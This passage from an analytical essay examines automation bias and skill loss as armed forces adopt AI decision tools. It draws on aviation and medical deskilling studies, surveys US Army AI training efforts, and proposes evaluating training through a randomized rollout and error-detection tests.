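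A fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming, but loss of skill may not explain all of it. The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations to nearly 1,400, including those done with the software. Doctors who used the software in the later period found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate. Busier schedules or different patients could have lowered both figures. A comparison with similar centres that had not adopted the software would help separate these causes.

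Aviation has studied the problem for longer. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. CSET describes a flood of alerts that made the situation hard to understand, and a concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A commander's ability to notice that a plan rests on an old report may likewise fade sooner than her ability to draw up an order.

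Airlines deliberately train pilots to prevent this loss. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly manually without reliable airspeed readings, the problem that began the Air France emergency. A headquarters could do the same by regularly planning by hand and, less often, running drills in which the software fails halfway through. Hawley warns that the extreme situations that most need human skill are also the hardest to reproduce in simulators.

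### What forces teach now

West Point teaches every cadet basic skills in working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". In December 2025 the Army created a career field, 49B, for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. US Army Pacific opens every commander's update with a "data minute" on ways to use generative AI or AI agents, according to Tuva Siegel on the website Warrior Maven. Scarlet Dragon, a joint training exercise, tests AI and data-sharing tools, according to Noll and McConnell's *Designing AI Integration*.

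Others have proposed more specific training. A 2023 article from NDU Press proposes dividing AI training into tiers, much as the Army teaches everyone emergency medical procedures and teaches medics more. Most people would learn to use the tools, while technicians would learn to adjust models and test them on new data. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a 2025 thesis by an officer named Edwards, who wants drone crews to study AI's limits and ethics and to train with military lawyers.

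These efforts are small compared with the number of users. Siegel cites a Pentagon official's figure of about 1.42 million additional AI users in a year, an increase of 1,775%, which implies growth from about 80,000 to 1.5 million. A few specialist officers and a short briefing can't give that many people practice with the mistakes their particular tools make.

Of these training efforts, only West Point's has published evidence about decisions, which comes from the comparison between cadets and the public. Siegel's account of the data minutes describes their purpose but gives no results. An exercise such as Scarlet Dragon can show that software works without showing that its users have learned to catch its errors. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the cadet study, told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training against automation bias "could be effective", but that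 cadets' training is "probably not representative" of the military at present.

### Using the rollout as an experiment

The Pentagon can't train 1.5 million people at once, so it could choose by lottery which units go first. Units still waiting would then serve as a comparison group at almost no extra cost. One group could get a standard course on AI, a second could practise with planted mistakes, and a third could practise writing orders and testing them against changed scenarios.

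Everyone would then take the same two tests. In the first, staff would judge recommendations from the software they use, some of them wrong, and researchers would count how many wrong ones they rejected and how many right ones they accepted. In the second, officers would write orders, and the software would plan from them after an unexpected change. Before seeing the plan, each officer would write down what she wanted done in the new situation. Researchers could then count how often the plan matched what she wrote, and how often the software asked her when it should have.

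The first test should include some errors after hours of uneventful work. If trained staff caught most errors in the first 20 minutes but few in the fourth hour, Hawley would be right that the limit is vigilance, and shorter shifts or a different division of work would help more than another course. Staff should also repeat both tests six months later and again after a major software update, because skills that don't carry over to a new version have to be retaught.

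West Point could answer a smaller question sooner by testing how well cadets resist wrong advice when they arrive and again before they graduate. If new cadets already resist it, the academy has selected careful people and its courses deserve less of the credit. If cadets improve much more over four years than university students of the same age, Kahn and colleagues' explanation becomes much stronger.
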